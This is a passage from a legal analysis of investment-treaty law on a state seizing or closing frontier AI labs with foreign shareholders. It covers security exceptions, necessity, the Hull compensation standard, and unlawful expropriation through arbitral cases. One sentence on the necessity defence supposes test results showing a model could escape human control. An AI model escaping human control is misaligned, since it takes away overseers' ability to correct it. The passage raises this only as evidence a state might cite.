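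India failed this test largely because of what it did with the spectrum. The committee took the frequencies from Devas without reserving them for the armed forces. Ministries then argued for almost four years about whether to use them for satellites or auction them to phone companies. Meanwhile, the telecoms department kept another 40 MHz of the S-band for commercial use. India said that its military needs had "crystallized" at a meeting in December 2009, but according to the minutes, the armed forces agreed to look for other ways to meet them.

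The different wording explains only part of the disagreement. The Deutsche Telekom tribunal also saw parts of some documents that were probably redacted in the Devas tribunal's copies. It agreed with Haigh, who had reached his conclusion under the looser Mauritian wording. A tribunal that saw the fuller evidence might have rejected India's defence under either treaty.

A joint project could easily repeat India's mistake. Under MacAskill's plan, the project would have a security purpose, but it would also sell equity, share profits and let member states benefit from a valuable technology. If A seized a lab's chips and its ministries then spent years debating whether to use them for safety research or a commercial service, A would struggle to show that security had required the seizure. The seizure would be easier to defend if the project's founding statute specified the dangers the project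 was meant to prevent and reserved the assets for that work.

The choice between these approaches could greatly change the compensation owed. Suppose A seized all the lab's shares and would owe their full value without the defence. If a tribunal accepted the defence for 60% of the seizure, as in *Devas*, A would owe Fund D $4 billion instead of $10 billion. Under the reasoning in *Deutsche Telekom*, A would owe the full $10 billion unless it proved that security had required the seizure.

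A could probably show fairly easily that some dangers of AI concern essential security. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* mentions surveillance and autonomous weapons among possible military uses. Preventing an AI system from helping to build a biological weapon should qualify too. Leading the world in a profitable technology probably would not, because the Deutsche Telekom tribunal required an interest at the core of the state's security, more important than an ordinary public interest.

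### Self-judging clauses

For foreign investors with treaty rights against the United States, *Seda v. Colombia* (2024) is probably more important than either India case. American investors had put money into a property development near Medellín. Colombian prosecutors began proceedings to confiscate the land because of alleged links to drug trafficking, and the project collapsed. Colombia relied on the security clause in its trade agreement with the United States, which covers measures a state "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests.

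Under a footnote to the clause, the tribunal in an investment case "shall find that the exception applies" if a state invokes it. Wolters Kluwer's *Angel Samuel Seda and Others v Colombia* describes the decision as the first publicly known award on a clause with this self-judging language.

Colombia mainly argued that the tribunal could not review its decision at all. IISD's *Colombia successfully invokes essential security interest exception* explains that the tribunal replied that it would have to interpret the clause even to decide whether it had that power. It concluded that each state could judge for itself which interests were critical to its security, but it still checked whether Colombia had invoked the clause in good faith. It found that Colombia had, and dismissed the whole case.

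*Self-judging security exception clause as a kind of carte blanche* also argues that tribunals should keep their jurisdiction over these clauses and apply a good-faith test. This prevents the most obvious abuses, but to win, an investor would need strong evidence that security was a pretext. Showing that the government had exaggerated the danger or overlooked a cheaper solution would not be enough.

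American trade agreements with South Korea and Singapore contain similar self-judging clauses, though only the Korean agreement has the footnote. Samsung, SK hynix, GIC and Temasek would therefore have to overcome such a clause if they brought a claim over a joint project. GIC and Temasek would be in a slightly better position without the footnote, but even they could lose a claim over an outright seizure of their shares, which would otherwise be the easiest kind of expropriation to prove.

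Foreign shareholders would have the best chance of defeating a national security defence if they had evidence that officials had chosen a lab for political reasons, or had wanted its profits and thought of security later. A public threat to punish the company for criticising the government, for instance, could be very useful evidence.

The United States might also hesitate to invoke the clause because other governments could follow its example. If the United States took Korean investors' AI shares and cited security as grounds for not paying them, South Korea would find it easier to invoke the clause against American investors, such as those in Coupang.

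### Security decisions about telecoms

Tribunals may also defer to a government's security concerns when they decide whether it treated an investor fairly. In *Global Telecom v. Canada* (2020), an Egyptian company wanted to convert its non-voting shares in a Canadian mobile operator into voting shares. Canada stopped it after a national security review, and the tribunal dismissed the company's claims. White & Case says the tribunal showed significant deference to Canada's decision.

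Global Telecom v. Canada would help a government that wanted to stop a foreign investor from gaining control of an AI lab. For example, refusing to let one of Anthropic's foreign partners convert its non-voting shares would resemble Canada's decision. The case is less useful to a government that bans a lab's work or takes its shares, because Global Telecom lost only the chance to gain control through shares it already owned.

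*Huawei v. Sweden* may provide a closer comparison. In October 2020 the Swedish telecoms regulator approved four companies to bid for 5G frequencies. It forbade them to install new equipment from the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE in the central functions of their networks, and gave them until January 2025 to remove existing equipment from either supplier. Huawei argues in its *Request for Arbitration* (2022) that the security concerns were vague and unsupported, that the ban will last 25 years, and that customers cancelled many orders because of it. It alleges discrimination, unfair treatment and expropriation.

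Huawei relies on China's 1982 treaty with Sweden, which has no security clause. Du (2022), in *Huawei Strikes Back*, still expects the company to find it hard to win. Du counts at least sixteen earlier investment cases involving national security. Ten were against Argentina, mostly over its economic crisis, so there is little precedent on bans of foreign technology.

The tribunal heard the case in London from 25 November to 5 December 2024. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) set June 2025 as the deadline for the last filings. No award had become public by early December 2026.

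If Sweden wins, other states will have more reason to think they can exclude a foreign technology company for security reasons even when the treaty has no security exception. The Netherlands would welcome that result in its dispute with Wingtech. If Huawei wins because Sweden singled out two Chinese suppliers, the decision might not help investors challenge a ban on frontier AI training that applied to every lab.

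### Necessity and the danger from AI

A state without a security clause can plead necessity under customary international law. Article 25 allows the plea only if the state meets all these conditions:

- The state faces a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest.
- Breaking its obligation is the only way to protect that interest.
- The breach does not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community.
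- The obligation itself does not rule out a plea of necessity.
- The state did not contribute to the emergency.

Survival is an essential interest, and a catastrophe that could kill a large part of the population would be a grave peril. Imminence is harder to prove. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), Hungary had abandoned a Danube dam project it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia, arguing that the dams threatened its drinking water and environment. The International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but it rejected Hungary's plea partly because the harm was too uncertain.

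Few AI researchers describe a catastrophe as certain. The survey that Druzin and colleagues cite concerns what AI could cause, and evidence that a disaster is possible is weaker than what the court seemed to want from Hungary. The International Law Commission's commentary is more flexible and accepts some scientific uncertainty if the available evidence clearly establishes the peril. Test results showing that a particular model could escape human control would therefore help A much more than a general forecast about the next decade.

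A state would also have to show that it had no other lawful way to prevent the danger, even a more expensive one. Investors could propose licensing, government inspectors in the labs, or a temporary halt to large training runs as alternatives. They could cite the short-lived order on Anthropic's models in June 2026 as evidence that a government can deal with a dangerous model without taking over the company.

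A could answer that inspectors might notice a danger too late and that a licence does not stop a competitor in another country. MacAskill's case for a monopoly would not prove that A had to own the lab, because Bostrom's single licensed company could pause too.

Even if A needed to own the lab, it would struggle to explain why it could not pay. If A met the treaty's other conditions for expropriation, its breach would be the failure to pay, and it would have to prove that not paying was the only way to avert the danger. Fund B and Fund D, the investors protected by treaties, together own $40 billion of shares. A large, rich state could hardly claim that paying them would cause a catastrophe. A small host state might have a better argument if the compensation would bankrupt it.

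Harm to other states' essential interests should be a smaller problem for A. The home states of Funds B and D would lose money, but a loss of that size would not normally threaten their essential interests. However, a government outside the project might argue that a monopoly on advanced AI endangered its security, particularly if the project had military uses.

A's earlier AI policy could defeat the plea by itself. Under the commentary, the plea fails on this ground only if the state contributed substantially to the emergency, so merely allowing labs to operate would probably not defeat it. A government that had subsidised the labs' data centres, bought their models for its armed forces and blocked safety legislation would be in a much weaker position. Deutsche Telekom similarly argued that India had caused its own shortage of spectrum by leasing it out. The tribunal said that the German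 treaty's security clause did not contain that condition, which is one reason a state would usually prefer to rely on such a clause.

Two cases about Argentina's economic collapse show how unpredictable these defences can be. At the start of 2002 Argentina ended the peso's fixed exchange rate with the dollar and stopped gas companies from charging tariffs calculated in dollars. Two American investors in those companies, CMS and LG&E, sued under the same treaty, which had an ordinary clause permitting measures "necessary" to maintain public order or protect essential security interests.

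In *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), the tribunal found that Argentina's economic crisis was severe but did not justify the breach, and that Argentina's own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis. It ordered Argentina to pay $133 million. In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), the tribunal accepted the emergency defence for the period from December 2001 to April 2003. It thought that the country had faced complete economic and social collapse, and that LG&E had not shown that Argentina caused the crisis.

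The *CMS* tribunal treated the treaty's security clause as if it contained all the conditions of customary necessity. A review committee later called this an error of law, but it had no power to correct the award on that ground. A different committee annulled the *Sempra* award for a similar mistake. The *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal kept the two defences separate, and a modern tribunal would probably do the same. A state could therefore fail to prove necessity and still win under a security clause.

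The seventeen-month limit in *LG&E* is also a problem for a permanent joint project, because a state that relies on necessity must resume its obligations once the emergency ends. State A might be able to justify an immediate halt after an alarming discovery in a lab, but it would need fresh evidence to keep the lab closed for years.

### Whether a successful defence removes the duty to pay

For a joint project, the most important question about these defences is whether a state that successfully invokes them must still compensate investors. Article 27 of the International Law Commission's articles leaves this open for necessity, providing that a successful plea is "without prejudice" to the question of compensation for material loss.

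The *CMS* tribunal said that Argentina would have owed compensation even if its defence had succeeded, because the investor should not have to bear the whole cost of protecting the country. The *LG&E* tribunal disagreed and required Argentina to pay only for losses outside the months covered by the defence.

*Investment tribunals, the duty of compensation in cases of necessity* explains a difficulty with the approach in *CMS*. If necessity makes the state's conduct lawful, the state has committed no wrong to compensate, so the duty to pay needs another legal basis. In an expropriation case, investors could cite the treaty's requirement to compensate even lawful takings. The state would answer that necessity also excused its breach of that requirement. The investors have the better argument if the state could have afforded to pay.

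A security clause gives the state a stronger position. The committee that reviewed *CMS* reasoned that when the clause applies, the treaty's substantive obligations, including the obligation to compensate, do not apply. The Deutsche Telekom tribunal agreed, which is partly why it read "essential security interests" narrowly. In the *Devas* decision reproduced by Transnational Dispute Management, the majority held that it had no jurisdiction over the security-related part of the measure, so the investors received nothing for that part.

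The investors in *Seda* argued that the clause allowed Colombia to keep its measure in place but not to avoid paying for it. The wording gives this argument some support, since the clause says that the agreement does not "preclude" security measures, and a duty to pay afterwards does not stop a government from acting. The *Eco Oro* tribunal had accepted a similar argument about an environmental exception, finding that Colombia could protect its wetlands but still owe compensation. The *Seda* tribunal dismissed the investors' case anyway. Unless a treaty expressly preserves the duty to pay, the case law on security clauses favours the state.

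Governments sometimes pay investors even when they act for security reasons. Britain paid the Chinese power company CGN £100 million when it excluded CGN from the Sizewell C nuclear project in 2022, and Wolters Kluwer suggests that the payment may have avoided an unlawful expropriation.

Domestic law may also require payment where a treaty would not. In *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*, Xu (2026) reports that a Copenhagen court ordered Denmark to compensate TDC NET, a Danish network operator that had to remove Huawei equipment. The court decided that the order to remove the equipment went beyond regulation.

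The security clauses in American trade agreements do not override the Fifth Amendment. If the US government took Samsung's shares, Samsung could lose in arbitration and still have a constitutional claim.

American law has an exception for some wartime destruction. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the army had blown up oil terminals in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing for them, although the army had paid for fuel and transport equipment. If the United States destroyed a model's weights in wartime to stop an enemy from capturing them, it could cite *Caltex*. The case would help much less if the joint project kept the weights and used them.

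## The "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation standard

If State A has no defence, it has to compensate Fund B and Fund D. Most investment treaties require it to pay the full market price at once and in cash. Lawyers call the treaties' phrase, "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation, the Hull formula after Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state who pressed it on Mexico in 1938.

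### Hull's notes to Mexico

Hull's first note on the subject was about farms that Mexico had taken for its agrarian reform, under which it had been expropriating land since 1915. According to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Mexican Ambassador (Castillo Nájera)* (1938), Americans valued the properties they had lost since August 1927 at $10,132,388. Most were moderate-sized farms. Mexico had paid for none of them and had said it did not expect to pay in full during the then-current president's term.

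Hull accepted that Mexico could take land for social reform. He wrote that the United States was carrying out reforms of its own and had paid the owners, including foreigners, promptly and in cash. He called it confiscation to take property without paying for it, even if the government intended to pay later.

Mexico's foreign minister, Eduardo Hay, replied that international law required neither immediate nor deferred payment for "expropriations of a general and impersonal character", as TIME reported in August of that year. He also argued that foreigners who choose to move to a country accept its risks along with its advantages, and can claim no more than its citizens can. Lawyers associate this view with the Argentine jurist Carlos Calvo, and it had wide support in Latin America.

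Hull answered that, on this theory, a government could justify depriving someone of their rights by depriving everyone else too. *Confiscatory Expropriation* (1938), an American legal commentary on the letters, sided with Hull and argued that a rule of international law can exist even if a few states reject it.

Oil was the larger dispute. In March 1938 President Lázaro Cárdenas had expropriated nearly all the foreign oil companies in Mexico, according to the U.S. State Department's *Mexican Expropriation of Foreign Oil, 1938*. In September he promised to pay them out of the profits from oil sales, according to *Mexico Firm*, a newspaper report. In the State Department's 1940 note to the ambassador, Hull complained that two years had passed without "one cent of compensation". He insisted that an expropriation was legal only if compensation was adequate, effective and prompt.

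The two governments settled without agreeing on the law. They agreed in November 1938 to settle the newer land claims, and Daniels (1939), in *The Ambassador in Mexico (Daniels) to the Secretary of State*, reported receiving the first cheque, for $1 million, in May 1939. The American oil companies got about $24 million plus interest under a 1942 settlement. The United States maintained throughout that the law required prompt payment in full, but it accepted instalments.

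### Two United Nations resolutions

After decolonisation, many more governments shared Mexico's view. In 1962 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1803, on states' permanent sovereignty over their natural resources, by 87 votes to 2 with 12 abstentions. It provided that an expropriated owner should receive "appropriate compensation" under the state's own rules and international law. American diplomats said that "appropriate" meant Hull's standard. Other governments thought the word allowed less compensation, and both groups could vote for the resolution because its wording was vague.

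The Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which the Assembly adopted in 1974, was much less favourable to investors. It kept the word "appropriate" but dropped the reference to international law. The expropriating state could consider every circumstance it thought relevant, and its own courts would settle disputes unless the states concerned agreed otherwise. If these rules applied to the joint project, State A's courts would decide what A owed Fund D.

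The Charter passed by 120 votes to 6. The United States, Britain, West Germany, Belgium, Denmark and Luxembourg voted against it, and ten states abstained, including Japan and France. General Assembly resolutions do not normally bind states, but they can be evidence of customary law, so arbitrators soon had to decide how much weight to give these two.

### The oil arbitrations

Libya nationalised the concessions of several foreign oil companies in the early 1970s. In *Texaco v. Libya* (1977), the sole arbitrator, René-Jean Dupuy, treated Resolution 1803 as a statement of customary law because both rich and poor countries had supported it. He did not give the 1974 Charter the same weight because most capital-exporting countries had not voted for it. But he ordered Libya to restore the concessions, so he did not have to decide how much compensation was appropriate. Libya later settled by supplying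 oil worth $152 million.

*LIAMCO v. Libya*, decided the same year by a different arbitrator, Sobhi Mahmassani, was less favourable to investors. He found that customary law no longer clearly required full compensation, including lost profits, and awarded the Libyan American Oil Company "equitable compensation" of about $80 million, less than half of what it had claimed.

*Aminoil v. Kuwait* (1982) fell between the two sides' positions. Kuwait argued that it owed an American oil company only the net book value of its assets (original cost less depreciation), the basis on which other oil companies in the region had settled. The tribunal held that those settlements did not establish a legal rule, because the companies had accepted them under economic pressure. It applied a standard of "appropriate compensation" and considered what profits the company could reasonably have expected. After deducting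 the company's debts to Kuwait and adding interest and an allowance for inflation, it awarded about $180 million.

Compensation at book value would give shareholders in a frontier lab far less than the market value of their shares. Most of a lab's market value comes from expected profits, and its main physical assets, the chips, lose value quickly. If the $500 billion lab had net assets of $60 billion on its books, Fund D would receive $1.2 billion for shares worth $10 billion. *Aminoil* is a good authority against paying so little, but it does not establish that customary law always requires full market value.

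### How Hull's words entered the treaties

Many governments that opposed Hull's standard at the United Nations accepted it in treaties. Egypt voted for the Charter in December 1974 and six months later signed a BIT with Britain that promised "prompt, adequate and effective compensation". Developing countries as a group might have preferred a weaker rule, but each could attract investors by promising better protection than its neighbours, which gave it a reason to accept the stronger one.

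Hull's formula is now standard. Iacovleva (2026), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Expropriation in Investment Arbitration*, finds that it recurs across major agreements in Europe, North America and Asia. Some BITs instead require "just" or "fair and equitable" compensation, which leaves tribunals more room to balance public and private interests. The wording can be misleading, though. China's 1986 treaty with Britain requires only "reasonable" compensation, but defines this as the investment's real value.

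Lawyers disagree about whether all these treaties have changed customary law. Investors can point to thousands of promises in nearly the same words, but governments can reply that states write such promises into treaties because custom does not already contain them. UNCTAD's *Expropriation: A Sequel* (2012) leaves open the possibility that "appropriate" compensation is still the customary standard.

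Tribunals rarely need to settle this dispute because nearly all modern cases rest on a treaty. Dolzer reports that they award fair market value almost automatically. The dispute still matters to investors whom no treaty protects. If the United States took MGX's shares in Anthropic and the United Arab Emirates brought a claim on MGX's behalf, the United States might be tempted to use the arguments that Hull rejected.

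### What the three words require

**Adequate** compensation is the investment's fair market value. Under the World Bank's guidelines on foreign investment, which UNCTAD quotes, valuers should consider the investment's nature, how long it has existed and the conditions in which it would have operated. If a state announces that it will seize a lab and the shares collapse as a result, it cannot pay the lower price.

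Treaties use two methods to keep news of a planned expropriation from affecting compensation. The British treaty with Egypt uses the investment's value just before the expropriation or its official announcement, whichever is earlier. The US agreement with South Korea uses the value just before the expropriation, but excludes any change that occurred because the plan was already known.

The difference could be very large for a fast-growing company. Suppose a government had announced in May 2026 that it would take over Anthropic, but waited until November to do it. Under the British wording, a 1% stake would be worth about $9.7 billion, based on the May funding round. Under the Korean wording, the tribunal would have to estimate what the stake would have been worth in November without the announcement. Judging by Anthropic's actual share price that month, it could be nearly $18 billion.

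**Prompt** compensation is paid without undue delay, but not necessarily on the day of the taking, because valuing a large company takes time. *Present State of the International Law of Compensation for Expropriated Property* (Clagett, 1989) sets out the capital-exporting countries' traditional view that the state must either pay by the time of the taking or have arranged for someone to determine the amount. Hull had asked Mexico to pay into an escrow account every month while the two governments valued the farms.

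State A could do something similar by creating an independent valuation panel and making a large first payment. Newer treaties also require interest from the date of the taking. At 5%, State A would owe $500 million in interest on Fund D's shares alone for each year of delay.

**Effective** compensation is money that the investor can use and take out of the host country. The Korean agreement requires it to be "fully realizable and freely transferable". The International Monetary Fund classes five currencies as freely usable: the dollar, euro, yen, pound and renminbi. Payment in one of these may still not be effective if, for example, a French fund is paid in renminbi into a Chinese bank account and exchange controls stop it from taking the money out of China.

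### What a joint project might offer instead of cash

A project that expects to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing would have good reason to save its cash. State A might offer Fund D one of the following for its $10 billion stake.

| Offer | Main problem | Can Fund D refuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-dated government bonds | Repayment is decades away, and the bonds may sell for less than their face value | Usually |
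| Shares in the project | They are not money and have no reliable price | Yes |
| A capped return | It may be less than market value | Yes, unless the shares already had that cap |
| Priority access to models | It is not money, and Fund D may have no use for it | Yes |

If Fund D refused, A would still owe it compensation and Fund D could go to arbitration. If A imposed the bonds or shares anyway, a tribunal would presumably deduct their value from its award.

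**Government bonds** are the closest of these to cash. Suppose A gives Fund D 30-year bonds with a face value of $10 billion that pay 2% interest, when investors could get 5% elsewhere. Discounted at 5%, the payments are worth only about $5.4 billion. The bonds would not be adequate compensation, even if Fund D could sell them the same day.

It would be much harder to object to bonds that paid the full market rate in dollars and that Fund D could immediately sell for $10 billion. But if A can issue such bonds, it can sell them to other investors and pay Fund D in cash. A government that insists on giving the bonds to the former owners probably suspects that nobody else would pay full price for them.

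The World Bank's guidelines allow a state with a severe shortage of foreign currency to pay in instalments, with market interest, over no more than five years. The guidelines are not binding, and a rich host state could hardly claim such a shortage.

**Shares in the project** might be attractive, because a monopoly on advanced AI could be worth far more than any single lab. MacAskill's plan would sell 23% of the project's equity in stages. If the project is worth $2 trillion, A could give Fund D 0.5% of it in exchange for its lab shares. But no market would have set that valuation, and if the project is really worth $1 trillion, Fund D would receive half of what A owes it. The project's member governments could also reduce its profits later by cutting prices or pausing development for safety reasons.

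A could avoid most of this difficulty by letting investors choose between $10 billion in cash and shares in the project. It might make the shares worth slightly more than the cash to encourage investors to take them. An investor who freely took the shares and signed a release would have little basis for complaint if they later lost value. An offer of shares would be easier to challenge if the only alternative were years of litigation, because an investor might then say that A had forced it to accept.

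**A capped return** would give investors their money back plus a fixed profit. If Fund D paid $2 billion for its stake and A offered three times that amount, the fund would make a $4 billion profit, but the payment would still be $4 billion below the stake's market value. A could cite *Aminoil*, where the tribunal found that the company had come to accept the idea of a moderate profit. That reasoning depended on the company's dealings with Kuwait, so it would not help A against a fund that had never agreed to any limit.

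Some investors have agreed to a cap on their profits. OpenAI originally capped its early investors' profits at 100 times what they put in, though it dropped the cap in its 2025 reorganisation. A buyer would pay less for shares with such a cap, so their market value would already reflect it. If the expropriating state introduced a cap as part of the takeover, a tribunal would probably treat it as part of the expropriation and ignore it when valuing the shares.

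Paying the capped return out of the project's future profits would also make the compensation slow and uncertain. Cárdenas made much the same offer to the oil companies, which would have had to wait until the company that replaced them made money.

**Priority access to models** could be very valuable to a company like Samsung, which could use the models to design chips. A sovereign wealth fund would have less use for it and might not be able to sell it. Access for Fund B's home state would not compensate Fund B, because the benefit would go to the government or to other companies. Priority access could make a voluntary deal more attractive, but A could not count it as payment unless the investor agreed.

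### British shipbuilders and the rights of foreigners

Britain's Aircraft and Shipbuilding Industries Act 1977 transferred 31 companies to two public corporations and gave many of their owners considerably less than they thought they were owed. The government paid for the shares at their average stock market price between September 1973 and February 1974, three years before it took them. Most of the companies were unlisted, so officials had to estimate what their share price would have been.

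In *Lithgow and Others v. The United Kingdom* (1986), the former owners accepted the nationalisation but challenged the price before the European Court of Human Rights. By the time the aircraft companies changed hands in April 1977, the main index of industrial shares was about 31% above its February 1974 average. Consumer prices had risen by 80% since January 1974, but the Act made no allowance for inflation. It also left out the premium that a buyer normally pays for control of a company, which the owners put at 34% on average.

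Payment was slow as well. The owners of Brooke Marine, a small shipbuilder, received £1.8 million in government stock in four instalments, the last almost three and a half years after the takeover.

The government had a reasonable explanation for choosing an early date. It wanted a price from before the threat of nationalisation affected the shares, and it would bear the loss if a company's business later declined. But it was not completely consistent. When the shipbuilder Drypool became insolvent, the government removed it from the bill instead of paying its shareholders the earlier price.

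The next government agreed that the terms had been "grossly unfair to some of the companies". It still refused to change them, because many people had sold their shares on the basis of those terms.

The owners lost on every point. The court held that compensation must be reasonably related to the property's value, but that a state pursuing economic reform may pay less than the full market price. The court would accept the state's choice unless that choice was clearly unreasonable. The owners had also argued for the Hull standard, because the European Convention on Human Rights refers to "the general principles of international law". The court replied that those principles protect only foreigners.

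A speaker in a House of Lords debate that November said the British government had asked the court to declare that its payments were prompt, adequate and effective (Hansard, 1986). The court did not need to decide that. One of the original applicants was French, but her complaint had failed at an earlier stage, so the case did not establish how much Britain would have owed a foreigner.

If State A copied the British method and used a price from two years earlier, when the lab was worth $200 billion, an investor from A with a 2% stake would receive $4 billion and might have no remedy at the European Court of Human Rights. Fund D holds the same stake, but its treaty would entitle it to $10 billion.

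The court had explained this difference a few months earlier in *James and Others v. The United Kingdom*, a case about English landlords. Foreigners usually cannot vote for the legislators who take their property, and nobody has to consult them first. Citizens have a say in their country's reforms and share in the benefits, so the state may ask them to bear more of the cost.

This reasoning is more persuasive for a foreign family with a farm than for a sovereign wealth fund with an office in Washington. Singapore's GIC can probably get a meeting with an American cabinet secretary more easily than a retired teacher whose pension fund owns the same shares. But governments also have reason to protect foreigners because they want their own citizens' investments abroad to receive the same treatment, and a country cannot easily demand full compensation from others while paying less at home.

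A government that dislikes the inequality can pay everyone full market value. The Fifth Amendment would largely require the United States to do so anyway. The difference is likely to matter more in Europe. Google DeepMind is based in London and belongs to Alphabet, an American company with no investment treaty to invoke against Britain. If Britain nationalised DeepMind, Alphabet could argue before the European Court of Human Rights that the Convention entitled it to the international standard. The court would then have to decide what that standard requires, a question it avoided in *Lithgow*.

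### Arguments for paying less than full value

Public spending created part of the labs' value. Governments paid for much of the basic research behind modern AI, trained many of the researchers and became important customers. On this view, which Sanders's argument about collective knowledge supports, full compensation would make the public pay for value it had helped to create.

The British government made a similar point about aircraft and shipbuilding companies, which had received large subsidies and depended on government orders. Yet the 1977 Act required officials to ignore public grants when setting compensation. A government that wants a share of the value can bargain for one when it provides the money, as the United States did in 2025 by converting subsidies for the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10%.

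Recovering public money from the right people is also difficult. Investors who bought Anthropic's shares at its flotation paid the company a price that already included any value the public had created. If the government then paid them half that price, they would bear the loss, while the founders and early backers who had already sold some shares would keep their profits. A general tax on capital gains would reach those profits more fairly.

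A better argument for paying less is that a lab's market value may be inflated by risks it imposes on other people. If a model caused a catastrophe, the lab could not pay for the damage, and its shareholders could lose no more than their investment. Part of the share price may therefore reflect profits the lab could earn only by endangering others.

The law can take some account of this without abandoning full market value. A sensible buyer would offer less for a lab because governments might impose expensive safety rules or make labs liable for accidents. But a tribunal would not let the expropriating state reduce compensation because buyers feared the expropriation itself.

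The cost to the state is the other main reason for paying less. Anthropic alone is worth more than the annual output of most countries. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which dealt with damage from a war between two very poor countries, worried in 2009 that large compensation awards could leave a state unable to meet its people's basic needs. Investment treaties normally have no exception for this, though, and a government that cannot afford a company can usually decide not to take it.

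If a state takes over a working lab worth $500 billion and pays $500 billion in compensation, it has a financing problem but is not necessarily any poorer, because it now owns the lab. It could borrow against the lab's profits or sell part of the lab to new investors.

Closing the lab would have a much higher net cost than taking it over to run it, because A would pay the same compensation without gaining a business. A government that acts only for safety could therefore face a larger net cost than one that takes the lab for profit. However, a genuine safety closure would be more likely to count as regulation, in which case A might owe nothing. If the tribunal still called it expropriation, the treaty would require A to pay full value, regardless of the public benefit.

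Supporters of a joint project may also worry that the prospect of an enormous bill would make governments hesitate in an emergency. Bostrom would see some benefit in that hesitation, because it would reassure foreign investors. Investors who expected to receive only half the value of their shares in a takeover would pay less for them now, which would make it harder for the labs to raise money. People who think frontier AI is developing too fast might not see that as a disadvantage.

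## Unlawful takings and how tribunals calculate the sum

The treaty allows expropriation only if it serves a public purpose, follows due process, is non-discriminatory and comes with payment. If State A expropriates the lab lawfully, it owes investors what their shares were worth at the time. If it breaks one of these conditions, it may owe more, because an investor can ask the tribunal to value the shares as of a date years later, when a successful lab could be worth far more.

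### Public purpose and due process

A tribunal tested all four in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *JSC DTEK Krymenergo (Ukraine) v. The Russian Federation* (2023). DTEK Krymenergo distributed electricity in Crimea, and continued to do so for ten months after Russia annexed the peninsula in March 2014. On 21 January 2015 the Crimean authorities added all its property there to a list of nationalised assets, and Russia paid the company nothing. Employees of a Russian state company arrived the same day with uniformed guards, demanded the keys and ordered the staff to leave.

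Russia argued that it had acted to protect the power supply. The tribunal accepted that aim as legitimate but also required the expropriation to be reasonably related to it, and found that it was not. The company only distributed electricity. Ukraine's grid operator decided when to cut Crimea off, so seizing the distributor would not have prevented the blackouts. Russia later added that it had been correcting a corrupt privatisation. The tribunal rejected this too, because no official document from the time mentioned that reason and Russia had not proved any corruption.

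A joint project could easily show a legitimate aim, but it might have trouble justifying why it took particular assets. The connection with preventing an AI catastrophe is obvious for a lab's weights and training chips, but not for its advertising business or its stakes in unrelated startups. Because a tribunal may ignore reasons that A's lawyers think of later, A would be wise to explain in the statute why the project needs each kind of asset.

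Hungary lost on public purpose in *ADC v. Hungary* (2006). It had taken back the operation of two Budapest airport terminals from a Canadian-owned group, citing its strategic interests and the need to align its laws with EU law. The tribunal wanted evidence of a genuine public interest and found none. It said the requirement would be meaningless if a government could meet it just by claiming such an interest.

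The DTEK tribunal held that due process did not require Russia to warn the company in advance, reasoning that in a food crisis or a financial collapse, a warning could defeat the purpose of the measure. An overnight seizure of a lab's servers could therefore be acceptable if A feared that someone would copy the weights abroad, provided that investors could challenge the seizure afterwards before an independent body. The tribunal was generous to Russia on that last point, accepting that an appeal to the Russian courts was available although the company said all similar appeals had failed.

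It was stricter about reasons. Owners must know clearly why the state took their property so that they can prepare a challenge, and Russia's vague references to a stable power supply did not meet that standard. A project whose evidence is secret could have trouble meeting it too. The June 2026 order to Anthropic would probably have failed this test if it had been an expropriation, because by the company's account it gave no details of the security concern. A could show the full evidence to a judge and give investors a clear summary.

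### Paying some investors and not others

Suppose A pays Fund B in full and Fund D nothing, because Fund D's government stayed out of the project. The DTEK tribunal used a test from *Saluka*, under which a state discriminates if it treats similar cases differently without a reasonable justification. Fund B and Fund D own the same kind of shares in the same lab, so A would have to justify the difference.

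Russia could not justify a similar one. The head of Crimea had said publicly that the purpose was to nationalise Ukrainian enterprises. Some Russian investors lost property under the same resolution, but the authorities offered them compensation.

A's most plausible justification is that it paid for Fund B's shares with money that Fund B's government contributed to the project. But that explains only where A got the money. A has still taken Fund D's shares, and Fund D's treaty does not make payment depend on the foreign policy of Fund D's government. If Fund D came from a hostile country, A might have a good reason to refuse it shares in the project, but that would hardly justify refusing to pay for the shares A took.

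The policy could also cost A more than it saves. A would save $10 billion by not paying Fund D on time, but if the lab would have been worth $800 billion by the date of the award, Fund D might claim 2% of that, or $16 billion.

A could also face a discrimination claim if its project takes one lab and exempts another, but the claim would fail if A applies the exemption consistently. When Venezuela nationalised support services for its oil industry on Lake Maracaibo in 2009, it released one contractor's ships because they had foreign flags and crews. Tidewater, an American-owned shipping business, claimed this was discriminatory. The tribunal in ICSID's *Tidewater v. Venezuela* (2015) rejected the claim because Venezuela had treated the foreign-flagged ships of Tidewater's own affiliates the same way.

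### Whether non-payment is enough

Tribunals disagree about whether a state that meets the other three conditions acts unlawfully merely by failing to pay. In *Tidewater*, Venezuela took the company's assets under a law that limited compensation to their book value, and it had paid nothing by the time of the award. The tribunal still called the expropriation lawful because it lacked only compensation, which the tribunal itself could determine.

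The tribunal reasoned that states that deny an expropriation rarely offer payment, so if non-payment alone were enough to make an expropriation unlawful, almost every expropriation would be unlawful and the treaty's own rule on compensation would hardly ever apply. It distinguished cases in which a state had made no offer, or one too small to be sincere. IISD's *ICSID tribunal finds Venezuela’s 2009 seizure to be lawful expropriation* gives the compensation as $46.4 million, which Venezuela then challenged.

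ConocoPhillips, an American oil company, lost three Venezuelan projects in 2007, and its tribunal was stricter. It decided in 2013 that Venezuela had broken the treaty by failing to negotiate in good faith over market-value compensation. IISD's *ICSID tribunal awards ConocoPhillips USD 8.7 billion plus interest* describes the expropriation as unlawful. Offshore Energy's *Nearly $9 billion win for ConocoPhillips as Venezuela loses arbitration case* says this entitled the company to full reparation. In January 2025 a review committee refused to annul any part of the award (Bloomberg Law's *ConocoPhillips Prevails in $8.7 Billion Venezuelan Seizure Case* (2025)).

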